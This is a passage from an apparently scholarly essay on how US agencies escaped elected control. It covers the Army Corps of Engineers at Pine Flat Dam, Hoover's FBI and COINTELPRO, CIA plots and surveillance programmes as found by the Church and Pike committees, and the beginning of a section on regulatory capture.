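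*United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Co* (Browning, 1976), a federal appeals court opinion, traces the fight through the committee records. In 1941 the House Flood Control Committee left the dam out of its main bill in deference to the president, but issued a separate report recommending the Corps. Roosevelt repeated his view in 1944, but Congress gave the dam to the Corps anyway. In *Water Resources People and Issues*, a collection of oral histories from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a former Bureau official recalls Maass's finding that the Corps, with Congress's help, "overrode" Roosevelt, who was "probably one of our strongest Presidents".

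Congress did grant Roosevelt's fallback request, which was to apply reclamation law to irrigation water from any dam the Corps built. The Senate adopted wording from Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, which became section 8 of the Flood Control Act of 1944. Browning concludes that neither side was "wholly victorious". In May 1946, Truman told his budget director to withhold the construction money until the government had settled how water users would repay their share (Truman 1946).

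The landowners kept fighting after the Corps finished the dam in 1954. Interior's lawyers rejected draft contracts in 1957 and 1961 that would have let owners escape the limit by paying construction costs. The government sued in 1963, lost in 1972 and won on appeal in 1976. The appeals court ruled for it again in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Co.* (Browning, 1982). Congress changed the law that October, and *43 USC 390ll* now exempts land served by Corps projects from the limit, unless a statute has made the project part of a reclamation scheme or Interior has supplied waterworks for the land. Pine Flat appears to qualify. If so, Congress gave the landowners in 1982 what it had denied them in 1944.

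None of this was secret, and an elected Congress made the main decisions. The Corps escaped the president's control, but little suggests that it could have defied the committees or the water users who supported it. Interior's pension office had been in a similar position with veterans. One powerful client group can protect an agency from a president but also tell it what to do, which is why Carpenter stresses the importance of having many client groups.

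The Corps also lacked the uniqueness that his theory requires, since the Bureau was offering nearly the same dam. Competition between the two mostly helped their clients. The interviewer in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral histories suggests that people who disliked the Bureau's terms could go to the Corps, which was cheaper for them in this case. In the late 1940s a commission under former president Herbert Hoover proposed merging the water agencies, but Congress never did so. A former Bureau official says in U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interviews that the Bureau favoured the merger because it was sure it would be the agency that survived.

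### What loosened the triangle

The National Environmental Policy Act gave outsiders a way to challenge agency projects in court. Since 1970 it has required federal agencies to publish a study of the likely environmental effects before they take major actions, and opponents can sue if the study is missing or inadequate. In January 1971 a federal judge halted work on the Cross Florida Barge Canal, a Corps project, in a suit that relied partly on the act. President Nixon ordered an end to construction a few days later. But the act does not forbid harmful projects, and the Corps built the New Melones Dam in California despite years of opposition.

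Other industries also had reasons to object. In 1974 railroads, which competed with barges, joined environmental groups in suing to stop the Corps from replacing a lock and dam on the Mississippi. Congress authorised the replacement four years later, but only with a new tax on barge fuel. Private power companies had campaigned against federal dams even earlier, and the oral histories suggest this is one reason water projects shrank as a share of the federal budget.

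Cost sharing changed what the clients wanted. The Heritage Foundation's *The Water Resources Development Act of 1979 (H.R.4788)* discussed a plan for states to pay 5 or 10 percent of a project's cost in cash and have more say in choosing projects. The Water Resources Development Act of 1986 went further, requiring local sponsors to pay half the cost of feasibility studies and at least 25 percent of the cost of flood-control works. Congress raised the flood-control minimum to 35 percent in 1996.

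In the earlier example, a district that has to pay 35 percent still wants its $100 million dam, because the $60 million in benefits exceeds its $35 million share. But it would now turn down a dam worth only $20 million to it, which it would have accepted when other districts paid nearly everything. Cost sharing therefore stops the worst projects but leaves many bad ones. Carter (2003) reported in *Army Corps of Engineers* that Congress was still considering reforms of the Corps' civil works early in this century.

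In his 1978 essay *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, the political scientist Hugh Heclo called the triangle idea "disastrously incomplete". A triangle implies a small, stable group that controls a policy. Heclo argued that students of government had been looking for triangles and missing much of what went on around them. He saw looser networks of officials, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and activists who came and went. They shared knowledge of an issue but often disagreed about what to do. The school-milk dispute fits his description fairly well. More people can raise an alarm in such a network, but voters have a harder time telling who is responsible for the result.

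Heclo did not claim that triangles had disappeared, and it is hard to say how many survive, partly because an alliance that works well produces few public fights. Pine Flat suggests that at least the old exchange still operates. Local interests now want to raise the dam by 12 feet, which would add about 120,000 acre-feet to a reservoir that holds a million. The Kings River Conservation District's *Pine Flat Dam spillway enhancement* (2025) lists the support of both California senators, four House members from both parties and three county boards. *Bigger Pine Flat plans doesnt mean it should be expanded* (Marszwaski, 2025), a critical newspaper column, says Jim Costa, one of the House supporters, never met a dam project he didn't like. A water projects act that President Biden signed in January 2025 directs the Corps to speed up a study.

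This support does not make the higher dam a bad idea, and the committee's support alone will not get it built. The Kings River Conservation District's *Pine Flat Dam Spillway Enhancement* said the study could start in 2026 at the earliest, and only if federal money came through. The study may take up to three years and cost up to $3 million. If the results support a higher dam, the project will need more federal money to proceed.

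## The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, 1924–1972

Unlike Pinchot, J. Edgar Hoover kept his job until he died. He ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for 48 years, under eight presidents. The bureau is part of the Justice Department, so his formal superior was always its head, the attorney general. Hoover had the broad reputation that Carpenter thinks an autonomous agency needs. He also kept secrets, so the public that admired the bureau knew only part of what it did.

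### How Hoover built his position

Hoover began as a reformer. By 1924 the bureau had a bad reputation for patronage and for its part in the Palmer raids, the mass arrests of suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920. That year Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone put Hoover, then 29, in charge and told him to investigate only violations of federal law. Hoover got rid of political appointees and looked for agents trained in law or accounting. Stone left for the Supreme Court within a year. Nicholas Katzenbach, who was attorney general in 1965 and 1966, doubted that anyone after Stone had fully controlled the bureau.

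In the 1930s the pursuit of famous gangsters made Hoover a national hero, and he worked hard to remain one. Books, films and television programmes celebrated his agents, often with the bureau's help. Its public relations division also kept a list of journalists who wrote favourable stories.

The bureau's permanent political intelligence work dates from 1936, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Hoover to watch communists and fascists. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) points out that the executive branch, not Congress, started this work. Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower all gave orders to investigate "subversive activities" or something equally vague. Because none of them defined the term, as the Church Committee found, Hoover could decide for himself who was subversive.

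Hoover also got around the people who were supposed to supervise him. From Roosevelt's time he often dealt directly with the White House, bypassing the attorney general. Hoover himself chaired the committee that Truman set up in 1949 to oversee domestic intelligence. In 1962 a division of the Justice Department took over the task, and its top two officials had come from the FBI. The division once told the bureau that it had "insufficient evidence" of any crime by a group it was investigating, but the bureau continued. Two years later the bureau asked for permission to keep investigating, and the division agreed, although the group had not significantly changed.

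The House subcommittee that handled the bureau's budget gave Hoover what he asked for, and sometimes more. Hoover also briefed its members in private. In 1958 he told them that he had an "intensive program" to "disorganize and disrupt" the Communist Party. In 1962 he described getting the party's hall bookings cancelled at the last minute and giving friendly reporters embarrassing questions to ask. According to the Church Committee, he apparently told the subcommittee more about such operations than he told the Justice Department or the White House. An FBI official who attended several of these briefings said that the members made "no critical comment". The right committee was conducting regular oversight, but it failed because the members didn't object to what they heard.

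Hoover had the control over his agents that attorneys general lacked over him. The agents had no civil service protection, so he could demote, transfer or dismiss them as he liked. He discouraged attorneys general from speaking to agents in the field, and an agent who complained to one risked his career with very little chance of success. Hoover kept some files personally, and for especially sensitive matters the bureau had a "Do Not File" procedure, which let headquarters supervise an operation while hiding it from the Justice Department.

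### Why an attorney general could not use his power

In December 1975 Katzenbach told the Church Committee that as attorney general he had "the formal power to fire" Hoover. But he said no attorney general could have imagined winning a fight with Hoover in the eyes of the public, Congress or the president without overwhelming proof of serious wrongdoing. Any such proof would have been in the bureau's files, which an attorney general could not get without the bureau's help. The Justice Department also depended on FBI agents to investigate its cases, so a feud would have damaged everything else an attorney general wanted to do.

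Threats of punishment could therefore do little to deter Hoover. His control of the evidence made detection unlikely, and his popularity kept the likely penalty small.

Katzenbach thought that being the attorney general's subordinate helped Hoover. When critics attacked the bureau, the attorney general defended it and took responsibility for it. An openly independent FBI would have attracted more suspicion. The respectable principle of keeping politicians out of police work also gave Hoover a good argument against any political appointee who wanted more say over investigations, whatever the appointee's motives.

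Even reading the bureau's memoranda was not enough to find out what it was doing. The memoranda often attributed information to a "highly reliable informant", which Katzenbach took to mean a person but which sometimes meant a hidden microphone. The bureau needed the attorney general's approval to tap a telephone, but until 1965 it could hide a microphone in a bedroom without it. For this it relied on a general memorandum that Herbert Brownell had written as attorney general in the 1950s. Katzenbach considered the memorandum an extremely weak basis for widespread bugging. The Church Committee found that the bureau often had no outside authority for opening mail and breaking into buildings.

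The bureau could rely on old approvals indefinitely. Katzenbach said that Hoover was satisfied if any attorney general had ever authorised an activity in any circumstances, or had received a memorandum from which he might have guessed at it. In October 1963, for example, Attorney General Robert Kennedy let the bureau tap the telephones of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King at his current address "or at any future address". According to the Church Committee, the bureau took this to cover hotel rooms and friends' homes where King stayed. Kennedy had asked for an evaluation after 60 days, but the bureau never sent one and he never complained. The bureau was still relying on his approval in April 1965, seven months after he had left office.

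In March 1965, Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach tried to control the FBI's bugging by requiring written approval for microphones as well as wiretaps, with renewal every six months. In a 1966 Supreme Court case about a hidden microphone, the bureau tried to show that earlier attorneys general had known about its bugging. His letters to Hoover on the subject became so bitter that Katzenbach decided he could no longer do his job effectively. He left that autumn, while Hoover remained director.

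Katzenbach had an interest in stressing how little he had known. Bureau files contained three memoranda from 1965, apparently initialed by him, reporting that agents had bugged King's hotel rooms. He said he did not remember them and would have objected. The committee found no sign that he had asked any questions. But in all three, the bureau reported microphones it had already installed and did not ask for permission, so the memoranda also support his account of how it treated him.

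### COINTELPRO

In the 1950s the Supreme Court narrowed the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government, and prosecuting Communist Party members became almost impossible. The bureau responded in 1956 with COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Its agents began using the methods they had used against foreign spies against Americans, to wreck groups rather than convict anyone. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), which drew on more than 20,000 pages of bureau documents and testimony from agents, describes five programmes.

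| Named target | Years | Whom the bureau went after |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Members, and later civil rights leaders and others supposedly under communist influence |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small party that the bureau conceded had never engaged in organised violence, and people who sponsored antiwar marches with it |
| "White hate" groups | 1964–71 | 17 Ku Klux Klan organisations and nine others, such as the American Nazi Party |
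| "Black nationalist" groups | 1967–71 | The Black Panther Party, most black student groups, and King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference |
| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Antiwar groups, underground newspapers, and students protesting about almost anything |

The bureau's targeting became looser over time, except in the Klan programme, which mostly kept to its list. One bureau witness could define the New Left only as "more or less an attitude". Agents targeted two students over a demonstration about four-letter words, even though they acknowledged that the New Left did not seem to be behind it.

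Field offices had to send every proposal for these operations to headquarters, where an assistant director or someone more senior, often Hoover, approved or rejected it. Inspectors then checked whether offices were participating actively enough. The official in charge of inspections testified that nobody had told him to check whether the operations were proper.

Just over a quarter of the approved actions spread propaganda, and about as many tried to split groups or turn them against each other. Agents wrote to activists' spouses to accuse the activists of adultery, and to employers to get people fired. They had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. Before the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, they filled in 217 forms offering demonstrators places to stay, using invented names and addresses that sent visitors on long, useless journeys. About 18 percent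 of the actions directly attacked speaking, teaching, publishing or meeting.

Other actions could have killed people. Agents falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. A section chief knew of no one who had been killed because of these labels. Asked whether that was due to luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." Agents also sent an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, an armed Chicago gang, claiming that the Panthers had "a hit out for you". Bureau offices reported at least four assaults as "results" of their work.

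Headquarters approved 2,370 actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party. Field offices reported results from only 527, or 22 percent, although they had instructions to claim a result when in doubt. Agents did not carry out every approved action. For example, they never set up a fake youth club that was to consist entirely of informants and imaginary people. But the total also omits similar tactics that agents used before 1956, and much of the campaign against King, which they filed under ordinary investigations.

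The Klan programme is the hardest to judge. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, sometimes with help from the local police, and bureau officials thought COINTELPRO had helped to break the Klan. Katzenbach defended the open surveillance and repeated questioning of Klansmen, which he had authorised, but said he had known nothing about anonymous letters to their wives. None of the bureau's witnesses thought the New Left programme had been generally effective.

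The bureau later claimed that its superiors had known. It could produce notices to senior officials about only two of the five programmes, those against the Communist Party and the Klan. In 1965, for example, Hoover sent Katzenbach a two-page letter about the Klan. One paragraph dealt with "disruption" and described how the bureau had exposed an insurance kickback scheme. Katzenbach replied praising the bureau's work with informants, and the bureau took this as approval of the whole Klan programme. According to the Church Committee, none of the notices mentioned methods that risked physical, emotional or economic harm. There is no record that any recipient asked for more information.

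Hoover ended the programmes in late April 1971, seven weeks after a burglary at an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026) dates the burglary to 8 March. Hoover's order still allowed similar actions in exceptional cases, and the Church Committee learned of three such actions.

Even afterwards, the Justice Department had trouble finding out what had happened. When it investigated COINTELPRO in 1974, it agreed to work from summaries written by the bureau. According to the summary of the letter to the Blackstone Rangers, the letter would blame the gang's leader for blocking the Panthers' programmes. The Church Committee compared this summary with the original and found that the bureau had left out the supposed murder plot and its own expectation that the letter might lead to reprisals.

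### The campaign against Martin Luther King

King was the most influential civil rights leader in the country, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson broadly supported his aims. The bureau suspected that one of his advisers was a secret communist. Robert Kennedy at first refused to let it tap King's telephones, then agreed in 1963. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms for nearly two years, starting in early 1964. One declared purpose was to collect material about his private life that would leave him "completely discredited".

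King had also criticised the bureau in public, which Katzenbach said was the greatest crime in Hoover's eyes. In November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was the "most notorious liar in the country". On 21 November, according to the Church Committee's chronology, the bureau mailed King a parcel containing tapes and an anonymous letter. King took the letter as an invitation to kill himself.

Four days later a news editor told Katzenbach that the FBI had offered to let one of his reporters hear tapes of King. Katzenbach and the head of the department's civil rights division flew to Johnson's ranch in Texas and urged him to stop such offers. Katzenbach also confronted Cartha DeLoach, the FBI official who had reportedly made them, and DeLoach flatly denied it. The journalists would not join Katzenbach in challenging the bureau. He believed that Johnson had intervened and that the offers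 had stopped.

Hoover's campaign against King was not a secret White House policy. Katzenbach called it a vendetta that went against the interests of both presidents, and there is little reason to doubt him, since a successful attack on King could have set off violence across the country. But people around Johnson knew part of what was happening. His aide Bill Moyers learned in 1964 that an agent had twice offered to play an embarrassing tape of King in the White House. Moyers told the Church Committee that he never asked why the bureau had it.

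Hoover seems to have stopped bugging King's hotel rooms in January 1966, while a Senate subcommittee was investigating electronic surveillance. Fear of publicity may have mattered more than Katzenbach's new rules, which agents had already broken three times in King's case. The wider campaign against him continued, and in March 1968, a month before his murder, headquarters told field offices to prevent the rise of a black "messiah" and named King as a candidate. The FBI kept trying to damage his reputation after his death.

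### When Hoover blocked a president

In June 1970 President Nixon, alarmed by protests against the Vietnam War, asked the heads of the intelligence agencies for a joint report on domestic unrest. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, used the report to draw up a plan for more wiretaps, mail opening and break-ins, with a permanent committee to coordinate the agencies. Nixon approved the plan in July. The Church Committee later learned that FBI intelligence officers had helped develop it.

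Hoover had already put his objections in notes to the report. He now took them to Attorney General John Mitchell, who went to Nixon, and within days Nixon withdrew his approval. Nixon later told the committee that he had worried about the disclosure of possibly illegal acts and the criticism that would follow, which was close to Hoover's argument.

It's hard to credit Hoover with much principle. His agents had opened mail and broken into buildings for years, although he had cut back on both in the mid-1960s, and COINTELPRO would continue for another nine months. Huston testified that Nixon considered the coordinating body the plan's most important contribution. That body would have given other people a say in Hoover's work. He was probably trying to protect the bureau from scandal and to avoid being supervised.

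Hoover's autonomy was still useful. A director whom Nixon could easily have dismissed might have accepted Huston's plan. The CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, did not stop it, and they hid from Nixon that they were already opening mail and reading messages. Huston later admitted to the Church Committee the danger that officials would move "from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign".

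Like the postal officials who refused to use their powers against Roosevelt's opponents, Hoover denied an elected president something he should not have had. But Hoover did so because it suited him, and the independence that let him refuse Nixon had also let him bug King against Katzenbach's orders. His victory was also incomplete, because two months later the administration still set up a central domestic intelligence body, the Intelligence Evaluation Committee in the Justice Department, though it only compiled and assessed what the agencies collected.

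### Why politicians put up with him

Katzenbach called Hoover one of the "most respected and feared men in American history". He gave several reasons other than blackmail for leaving Hoover alone, and he did not describe Hoover threatening any president or attorney general with a file. Many people still suppose that Hoover survived by blackmail, and the King tapes show that the bureau would use someone's private life to ruin him. Hoover may not have needed to make threats, because a politician who suspected that the bureau had a file on him could imagine what was in it and how it might be used.

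In her biography *G-Man* (2022), the historian Beverly Gage puts more weight on consent. Hoover was popular, and politicians in both parties wanted much of what he did. The committee's files contain good evidence for this. A former official recalled that in 1967 the Justice Department received about fifty letters a week from Congress demanding that it jail people like the black activist Stokely Carmichael. The head of the COINTELPRO unit said strangers at parties used to tell agents how much safer they felt.

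Consent cannot be the whole explanation, because Hoover worked hard to hide what the bureau did. Katzenbach asked why the bureau would have sought approval from attorneys general who would certainly have refused it. Much of the public's admiration also depended on the belief that the bureau obeyed the law. Hoover's reputation discouraged anyone from investigating the bureau, which in turn protected his reputation.

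Another reason, according to the Church Committee, was that presidents, their aides and attorneys general had requested and used political intelligence, including reports with intimate details of critics' lives. The committee argued that officials who accepted such reports could not credibly hold the bureau to high standards. Attorneys general also demanded information without setting limits on how the bureau could get it. In 1967 Ramsey Clark asked for intelligence on urban riots, and the bureau responded by recruiting informants across black neighbourhoods. As late as 1972, an attorney general said he did not know whether the FBI had any guidelines for domestic intelligence investigations.

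Hoover probably kept his job mainly because he was popular and useful. He was a national hero who sent presidents reports on their critics, so they had reason to keep him even if they did not fear blackmail. Such fear may also have contributed.

The explanations imply different remedies. Katzenbach considered Hoover a historical accident and thought public exposure alone would make another like him very unlikely. That view fits the ten-year limit Congress placed on directors' terms in 1976. The committee thought the politicians' conduct mattered as well, which called for rules such as the guidelines the attorney general issued the same year.

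Hoover died on 2 May 1972, and his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed his personal files. She later said they contained only private correspondence, which nobody can check. Another set, the "Official and Confidential" files, survived, and the Justice Department sent the Church Committee a memorandum about them in 1975. But historians cannot know how typical the surviving files are, or whether some politician kept quiet because of something in the destroyed ones. The absence of a written threat is weak evidence that Hoover made none, since he had every reason to keep one among the files Gandy destroyed. COINTELPRO is much better documented, because Hoover insisted that his agents get written approval for nearly everything they did.

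## Secrecy and deniable orders in the intelligence agencies

The CIA officers who plotted to kill Fidel Castro, the communist leader of Cuba, were careful even about what they said aloud, while Hoover's agents had to put their proposals in writing. In 1975 the Church Committee could not determine whether any president had told the officers to kill him.

Besides gathering intelligence, the CIA carries out covert action, which means operations to influence events abroad that are planned to hide the sponsoring government's role. The 1947 law that created the agency did not mention such operations. According to the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the CIA got its authority for them that December from a top secret directive of the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials. In 1962 the agency's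 chief lawyer concluded that only the broad terms of a later council directive limited its activities. The Church Committee noted that secrecy was also one of the excuses for leaving the law vague. The public therefore could not tell what the agency was allowed to do or whether it was staying within those limits.

### How secrecy removes control

Intelligence agencies tell each person only what that person needs to know. This limits the damage a spy can do, but it also lets the people running an operation decide which of their superiors need to know about it. Edwards, the CIA's head of security, wrote in 1962 that six people had known of one plot against Castro. Five years later the agency's inspector general put the number at thirteen.

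Cover stories hide an operation from people who might otherwise ask about it. The CIA bought untraceable supplies through companies that consisted of little more than letterheads and bank accounts, as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992) describes. (It then sometimes shipped the goods by American military air-pouch.)

Plausible deniability means arranging orders and records so that a leader can credibly deny having known of an operation. It began as a way for the United States to deny its role to other countries. The Church Committee found that officials had extended it to conceal the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates also withheld information from superiors so that the superiors could deny knowing it. People spoke in hints, which could leave everyone unsure whether a president had given an order. A hint is also more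 likely to be misunderstood as it passes through more people. If each of three people has an 80 percent chance of understanding a hint as the speaker meant it, all three will understand it correctly only about half the time.

From 1955 a small group of senior officials, the Special Group, was supposed to approve covert operations. Its chairman usually decided which ones the president needed to consider. The committee called the group a "circuit breaker" because it kept these decisions out of the president's office.

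### The order to kill Castro

In August 1960 Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, asked Sheffield Edwards to find someone who could assassinate Castro. Bissell remembered their early conversations as being about a "capability" to kill Castro, in case somebody decided that they should. Edwards gave the job to one of his division chiefs, who approached Robert Maheu, a private investigator. Maheu recruited the gangster John Rosselli. The cover story was that businessmen wanted their Cuban investments back. Rosselli brought in two more gangsters, Sam Giancana and Santos Trafficante, and Trafficante suggested a Cuban exile who claimed to have a contact in a restaurant where Castro ate. That contact, who was supposed to administer the poison, was seven steps away from Bissell.

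CIA technicians made pills containing botulinum toxin and tested them on monkeys. The exile received the pills in early 1961, along with an advance of probably $10,000, but Castro survived. Edwards thought Castro had stopped going to the restaurant. Maheu had heard the Cubans were waiting for a "go signal" that never came, and he did not know who was meant to give it.

Tracing the plot up the chain of command is no easier. Edwards and Bissell said they briefed the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, around late September 1960, after the agency had approached the gangsters. According to the inspector general's account, Edwards deliberately avoided any "bad words" and described "an intelligence operation" that ran "from A to B to C". Dulles only nodded, which Edwards took as approval.

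Bissell was sure that Dulles had understood. One of the inspector general's investigators thought that avoiding the bad words had made it less likely that he did. Edwards told the FBI in 1961 that Dulles knew nothing of the dealings with Maheu, but Bissell thought Edwards said this to protect Dulles. Dulles died before the Church Committee started work, so it could not ask him. However, in December 1959 he had approved a recommendation to give "thorough consideration" to "the elimination of Fidel Castro", which makes it harder to believe that he did not understand. The committee received that document only after it had begun printing its report, too late to question anyone about it.

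John McCone, who replaced Dulles in November 1961, apparently did not get even a hint of the plot. William Harvey, the officer who took it over, gave Rosselli more poison pills in April 1962. Harvey testified that he and his superior, Richard Helms, had agreed not to tell McCone. Helms did not remember the agreement but did not dispute it. Harvey reasoned that the plan was still untested and that McCone need not be burdened with it unless it looked likely to work. McCone would then have heard about the killing only when there was little time left to forbid it. By Harvey's account, McCone told him that August that he might be excommunicated if he got involved in an assassination. Harvey still did not tell him about the plot.

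In May 1962 Edwards and the CIA's general counsel told Attorney General Robert Kennedy about the plot. They said it was over, but Harvey had handed over the pills about two weeks earlier. McCone found out in August 1963, after a Chicago newspaper linked Giancana to the CIA. An FBI informant had reported in October 1960 that Giancana was telling friends Castro would soon be dead.

The secrecy also gave the CIA's recruits leverage over the agency. When a sheriff in Las Vegas arrested a man who had tapped a telephone for Maheu, the CIA objected to prosecuting Maheu, and the Justice Department dropped the case. When a Senate committee investigating invasions of privacy wanted Maheu to testify in 1966, he suggested to the CIA that publicity might expose his earlier work. The agency's general counsel spoke to the committee's chairman, and the committee did not call Maheu.

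Did a president order any of this? The Church Committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony and could not say. CIA officers might have acted without clear authority, or a president might have given an order and hidden it successfully. As with Hoover's supposed threats, the lack of a written order settles little. The same problem arose over Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader whom the CIA planned to poison in 1960. One official at a meeting that August believed that he had heard President Eisenhower order the killing, while other members of the administration testified to the contrary. (Congolese rivals killed Lumumba before the CIA used its poison.)

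The committee blamed CIA officers for not telling their superiors what they were planning, and the administrations for not ruling out assassination even though they were openly hostile to these leaders and had approved other violent operations against Castro, including an invasion. Helms defended himself partly by saying that McCone had never told him not to kill Castro. McCone's assistant swore that he had told Helms of McCone's opposition, but Helms doubted that the conversation had taken place. A short written ban would have settled the matter without weakening a president's deniability, since a president would have no reason to deny forbidding an assassination.

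A ban would also have needed someone to check that officers obeyed it. After President Kennedy's assassination, according to a CIA file, the agency decided that it could have no part in killing a head of government. Yet in early 1965 it put a Cuban who wanted to kill Castro in touch with an exile leader who could get him a silencer. It arranged this so that neither man knew the CIA was involved.

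### Letters, telegrams and files on Americans

The 1947 law barred the CIA from having police powers or "internal security functions". The agency spied on Americans at home anyway, as did the National Security Agency (NSA). The Church Committee's volumes describe four main programmes.

| Programme | Years | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening | 1953–73 | Opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters, mostly to or from the Soviet Union |
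| CIA Operation CHAOS | 1967–74 | Looked for foreign influence on American protest movements, indexed some 300,000 names and kept files on about 7,200 Americans |
| NSA SHAMROCK | 1945–75 | Obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three American companies, at first through an army predecessor |
| NSA watch list, called MINARET from 1969 | 1967–73 | Searched intercepted international messages for the names of more than a thousand Americans |

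Different people outside the agency knew about each programme. According to the Church Committee, the FBI discovered the mail opening in 1958 and began sending the CIA its own requests. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) lists Martin Luther King among the targets. The Post Office had to hand over the letters, but J. Edward Day, postmaster general in 1961, testified that when Dulles came to tell him a secret, he told Dulles he would rather not know it.

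CHAOS had the most support from the White House. President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, and both he and President Nixon received CIA reports on this. In 1969 Helms warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that one report's section on American students went beyond what the law allowed the CIA to do, and the programme grew that year. The White House therefore knew that the agency was exceeding its powers, but the public and most of Congress did not.

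The telegraph companies worried that SHAMROCK was illegal, but the secretary of defence reassured them in 1947, and his successor did so in 1949. There is no good evidence that any president after Truman knew about SHAMROCK, so the NSA seems to have continued it for a quarter of a century on permission from people who had left office. Hoover relied on old approvals in much the same way.

The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and other agencies supplied names for the NSA's watch list, so they knew at least part of what the NSA was doing. The NSA kept its own name off the resulting reports, which made them harder to trace. Attorney General Elliot Richardson had the authority to end the practice, and he told the agency to stop in October 1973, soon after he learned of it.

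### The poison that Nixon had ordered destroyed

Unlike most of these cases, the shellfish toxin case leaves no room for argument about what the president wanted. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and ordered existing stocks destroyed. The CIA kept about 11 grams of the toxin anyway. *Church Committee Created*, a short history of the Senate inquiry, calls this a direct violation of a presidential order and says the stock was large enough to kill thousands of people.

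Helms, then the CIA's director, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of the toxin, but he had not put the order in writing. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, testified that he had decided to keep it because it was valuable for research and difficult to replace, and because he thought Nixon's order applied only to the Defense Department. The agency found the toxin in one of its own laboratories in 1975.

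Nobody seems to have planned to use the poison, so this was a mild form of rebellion. It is still alarming that a middle-ranking official could quietly disobey a president and a director for five years, and that neither of them had anyone check the laboratory.

### How Congress was kept out

While Church investigated for the Senate, a House committee under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, began by examining intelligence spending. It estimated that intelligence cost at least three to four times what Congress had been told. Part of the gap arose because Pike's staff counted items, such as battlefield intelligence, that the official total left out. William Colby, then the CIA's director, said that deciding what counted as intelligence was "a judgment call". But Congress could hardly use its power over spending when nobody could tell it how much was being spent.

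The House Select Committee on Intelligence also found that the usual checks on spending barely worked. Congress funded the CIA as a single budget item, so its director, William Colby, could move money from analysis to covert action without asking anyone. Six people in the White House budget office worked full-time on foreign intelligence, and three of them had come from the CIA. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had given up auditing the CIA by 1962 because the agency let it see so little. Yet in 1966 the CIA paid a private consulting firm $55,725 to study its purchasing and gave the firm complete access. The committee's staff waited five weeks to see the firm's report and could read it only at CIA headquarters.

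The Ford administration was most determined to keep control over what the committee could publish. In September 1975 Pike released part of a CIA assessment of Egypt before the 1973 war with Israel. The administration objected to four words, "and greater communications security", because they showed that the United States could monitor Egyptian communications. According to Haines (1998), in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, Kissinger had already leaked the same information to two journalists. President Ford cut off the committee's access to classified documents, then restored it two weeks later, after Pike agreed that the president would have the last word in such disputes.

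In January 1976 the House voted by 246 to 124 to hold back the Pike Committee's report until the president certified that it was safe to publish. Pike complained that the House had "voted not to release a document it had not read". A newspaper printed most of the report anyway. Church got on better with the agencies, but his committee still cut three chapters at their request from the published version of *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), including one on budget oversight, although senators could still read them.

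Congress sometimes knew about covert operations. According to *Church Committee Created*, when J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, learned that the CIA had worked against Chile's elected government, he said he disapproved of meddling in foreign elections, "but it has been a long-continued practice".

### Was the CIA out of control?

Today in Civil Liberties History's *Senator Church Calls CIA "Rogue Elephant"* dates Church's "rogue elephant" remark to 18 July 1975 and says he later repudiated it. Pike began with much the same suspicion but changed his mind. His committee concluded that the CIA, "far from being out of control", had been "utterly responsive" to the president and the national security adviser.

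Pike had good evidence from his staff's review of ten years of covert operations approved by the Forty Committee, the new name for the Special Group. People outside the CIA had proposed most of the paramilitary operations and arms shipments, often over the agency's objections. The Church Committee found that in 1970 Nixon told the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile and not to consult the Forty Committee about it. The CIA obeyed, although the president was bypassing the system of control.

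However, a review of approved operations misses those that nobody submitted for approval. The officers who hired gangsters to kill Castro had decided not to tell the Special Group. Pike's review also went back only to 1965, the year the last of the Castro plots ended. His committee conceded that the CIA's director decided which of the agency's own proposals were sensitive enough to need higher approval. The CIA had submitted 88 percent of the projects in the Forty Committee's records. The Forty Committee held one formal meeting in 1972 and none in the next two years. It could approve projects by telephone, but was poorly placed to reject them without meeting.

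Pike's verdict fits Chile and CHAOS well. Church's phrase fits the toxin and Harvey and Helms's dealings with McCone, whatever the presidents knew. Mail opening and SHAMROCK fall between the two, because the agencies had some early encouragement and then continued without asking again. On the whole, Pike was closer to the truth about presidents. But the CIA's obedience to them did little to reassure Congress, which had forbidden the agency any internal security role and did not know for two decades that it had taken one on.

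## Regulatory agencies captured by the industries they regulate

Regulators mostly work in the open, unlike the CIA, but elected officials can still lose control of them to the companies they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission five years earlier. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to take the railroads' side more as it aged.

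Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own actions, consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen without the friendly committee that an iron triangle requires.

### How commissions grow old

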